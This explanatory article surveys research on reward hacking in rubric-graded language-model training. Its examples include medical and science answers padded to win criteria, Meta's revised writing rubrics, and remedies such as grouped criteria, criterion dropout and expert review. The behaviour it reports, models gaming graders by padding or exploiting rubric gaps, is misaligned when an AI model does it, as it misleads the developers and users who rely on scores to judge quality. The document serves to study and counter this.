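To detect reward hacking, researchers save copies of the model during training and grade them with something not used to compute the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 training steps (updates to the model) in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to test questions.

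On medical questions, the scores both judges gave rose at first. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. Greater strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores throughout, but not why its scores fell while the other's rose.

| Experiment | What rose | What fell | When they parted |
|---|---|---|---|
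| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Training judge's score | Stronger judge's score, from 31.2% to about 28% | Step 240 of 600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Training judge's score | Stronger judge's score, from 67.5% to about 46% | About step 200 of 600 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Training judge's score | HealthBench score, from 29.3% to 27.7% | Step 200 of 475 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | HealthBench score, from 26.6% to 32.1% | Score on physicians' general criteria, from 54.1% to 26.0% | Mostly within 50 of 300 steps |

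In the science experiment, every answer from late in training reached the length limit, so part of that steep fall may come from answers that were cut off.

HealthBench is the independent measure in some rows of the table and the misleading score in others. Most of its criteria also reward an answer for including something, so a model that has learned to add material can score higher on HealthBench too. In the last experiment, the physicians' criteria tested whether the answer got the main decision right for the particular user. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried.

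A language model also applied those criteria, and it was not very accurate by HealthBench's own test. But two judges working without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in 94%. The untrained model's answers also had flaws, since they were cautious and missed most of the requirements in the detailed rubrics.

With the same training method, the score on independent criteria fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue but rose by 16 in writing, where both judges nearly always preferred the trained model. The researchers do not know why writing is different.

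### A weak judge or an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes. To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and had a panel of three stronger models check them, then calculated the share that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

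Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They counted a requirement as met when the answer met only part of it, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. The first kind made up 36% of the errors, which is another reason for each criterion to measure only one thing.

A better judge did not fix the rubric. The three panel models compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained one. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%, and their ratings suggest why:

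| Rating from 1 to 7, without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the second comparison, the judges had instructions to mark down long answers with several errors, which favoured the untrained model. No people compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41, perhaps because those rubrics contain more penalties.

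### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Researchers at Meta tried to build rubrics that a model could not satisfy with padding. They published the work on a blog in September 2026, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave a full account in October.

They began by testing existing judges. They removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from each of a set of good computer science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges, and saw each pair in both orders. The models preferred the AI-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When a model generated a rubric for each section, the AI text scored higher every time.

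The generated rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded attempts to summarise the whole paper in one section. The human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues then changed the instructions from which a model writes these rubrics. In each round, another model received the current instructions, the average gap between human and AI scores, and the cases where the AI text had won. It then proposed a revision meant to widen the gap in the human's favour by rewarding real quality rather than penalising superficial signs of AI writing. On five papers not used in this process, the gap (human minus AI) rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. Much of the change came from the AI text's score falling from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selectivity, concision, and keeping to the section's purpose.

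The method assumes that the published section is better than the replacement. This is plausible for good papers, but no independent readers checked it. One result supports the assumption. Human authors scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6 on high-quality papers, but only 0.37 points higher on low-quality ones. If the rubrics simply detected AI writing, the gap would probably have been about the same for both groups of papers.

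The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After the first round of training, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, where the human original counts as 10. They then built new rubrics to catch its remaining faults. It scored 7.0 on these, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model. The model had learned to satisfy the first set of rubrics at the expense of qualities that the new set measured. The researchers used both sets in a second round of training and kept a third set only for evaluation.

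| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

When the models are ranked by their lowest scores, the trained model comes first, but it ties with Claude Opus 5.5 on the third set of rubrics, the only set it was not trained on. The second set scored eight of the ten models tested above the human authors. It detected the faults of the model it was built for, but it did not favour expert writing in general.

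Results varied with the kind of text. On story continuation, one round of training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every other model tested. On Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues think this is partly because the judge that supplied the reward may have been too weak for the task.

The story rubrics also did not capture a visible change in style. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human authors' text, 13 in the untrained model's and 27 in the trained model's. When the researchers added a program that rewarded similarity to the human text in features such as sentence length and punctuation, the trained model's average fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

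### Has Meta solved the problem?

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". "AI slop" is a common name for fluent, low-quality AI text.

The human evidence for this consists of 38 judgments, all made by the researchers themselves without knowing which model had written which text. They preferred the trained model's version in 16 of 18 comparisons of AI-written sections for their own papers and in 19 of 20 comparisons of story continuations.

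Each result is very unlikely to be due to luck, and authors are well placed to judge what a section of their own paper needs. But the researchers knew which faults their method was designed to remove and may have looked for those in particular. More importantly, every comparison was with the untrained version of the same model, not with the expert original or a leading model. The judgments therefore show that training improved a mid-sized model's writing, but not that the model writes as well as an expert.

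The October report is more careful than the announcement. It calls the human tests small and preliminary, says the trained model's text was not perfect, and warns that the rubrics may still favour that model. In a fair test of the larger claim, researchers outside the project would choose between the trained model's sections and the published ones.

### Remedies during training

Penalising long answers, the most obvious remedy, may treat only a symptom. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed their score on the physicians' criteria. Another common penalty, for moving too far from the original model, restored that score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

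Grouping the criteria, so that a model earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, helped more. In the bakery example, suppose the 8 points for explaining the law and mentioning the risks can only be earned together, and the chances of meeting each criterion are independent. The memo that analyses one risk then averages 0.324, and the one with twelve risks averages 0.332. Padding now raises the average score by less than 0.01, compared with more than 0.05 before.

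| Reward | Physicians' general criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1% | 26.6% |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0% | 32.1% |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void a group's points | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7% | 34.9% |

A single score for the whole rubric did as well as the more elaborate method, and it was the best version in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Judging criteria separately often gives more accurate verdicts, but adding them up lets a model offset a serious omission with easy points. Even so, all the trained models scored far below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria.

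Xia, Xu and Shi (*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, 2026) found a similar trade-off within rubrics, where some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose. They compared answers separately on each aspect, so that an aspect with many criteria could not dominate.

Yang and colleagues instead removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. Removing half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined after their peak, but by less. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made the medical result worse than leaving the reward unchanged.

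### Stopping in time and asking experts again

In the medical experiment, the best score at any point in training was 31.5% with half the criteria removed and 31.2% with all of them kept. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have worked nearly as well as removing criteria, but the training judge's scores did not show when the peak occurred, so a developer needs a separate judge to find it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so a developer could afford it for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

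Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Neither signal is enough if the rubric is flawed, because a separate judge applying the same rubric will reward the same padding. The developer also needs some grades given without the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins, which should help with defects that can be foreseen. Others appear only once a model has found them, which is why Meta rebuilt its rubrics between rounds. In a small trial on stories, Li and colleagues updated the rubrics continuously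 while the model trained. Its score rose from 2.8 to 6.0, compared with 8.2 when it trained on fixed rubrics. However, the test used those same fixed rubrics, which favoured the model trained on them.

Ye and Benton (2026) train a model on an automatic reward and stop when further training begins to make the work worse. They then collect written feedback from experts on a small number of new outputs, use it to update the reward, and resume training.

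Having experts review the model's current work is the most direct remedy, because they can see tricks that did not exist when the rubric was written. After each round of training, the law firm could have its lawyers compare 20 pairs of memos, each with one memo from before the round and one from after, without using the rubric or knowing which is which. If they prefer the older memo in 15 or more pairs, the firm should go back to the earlier model and find out what the rubric has been rewarding.
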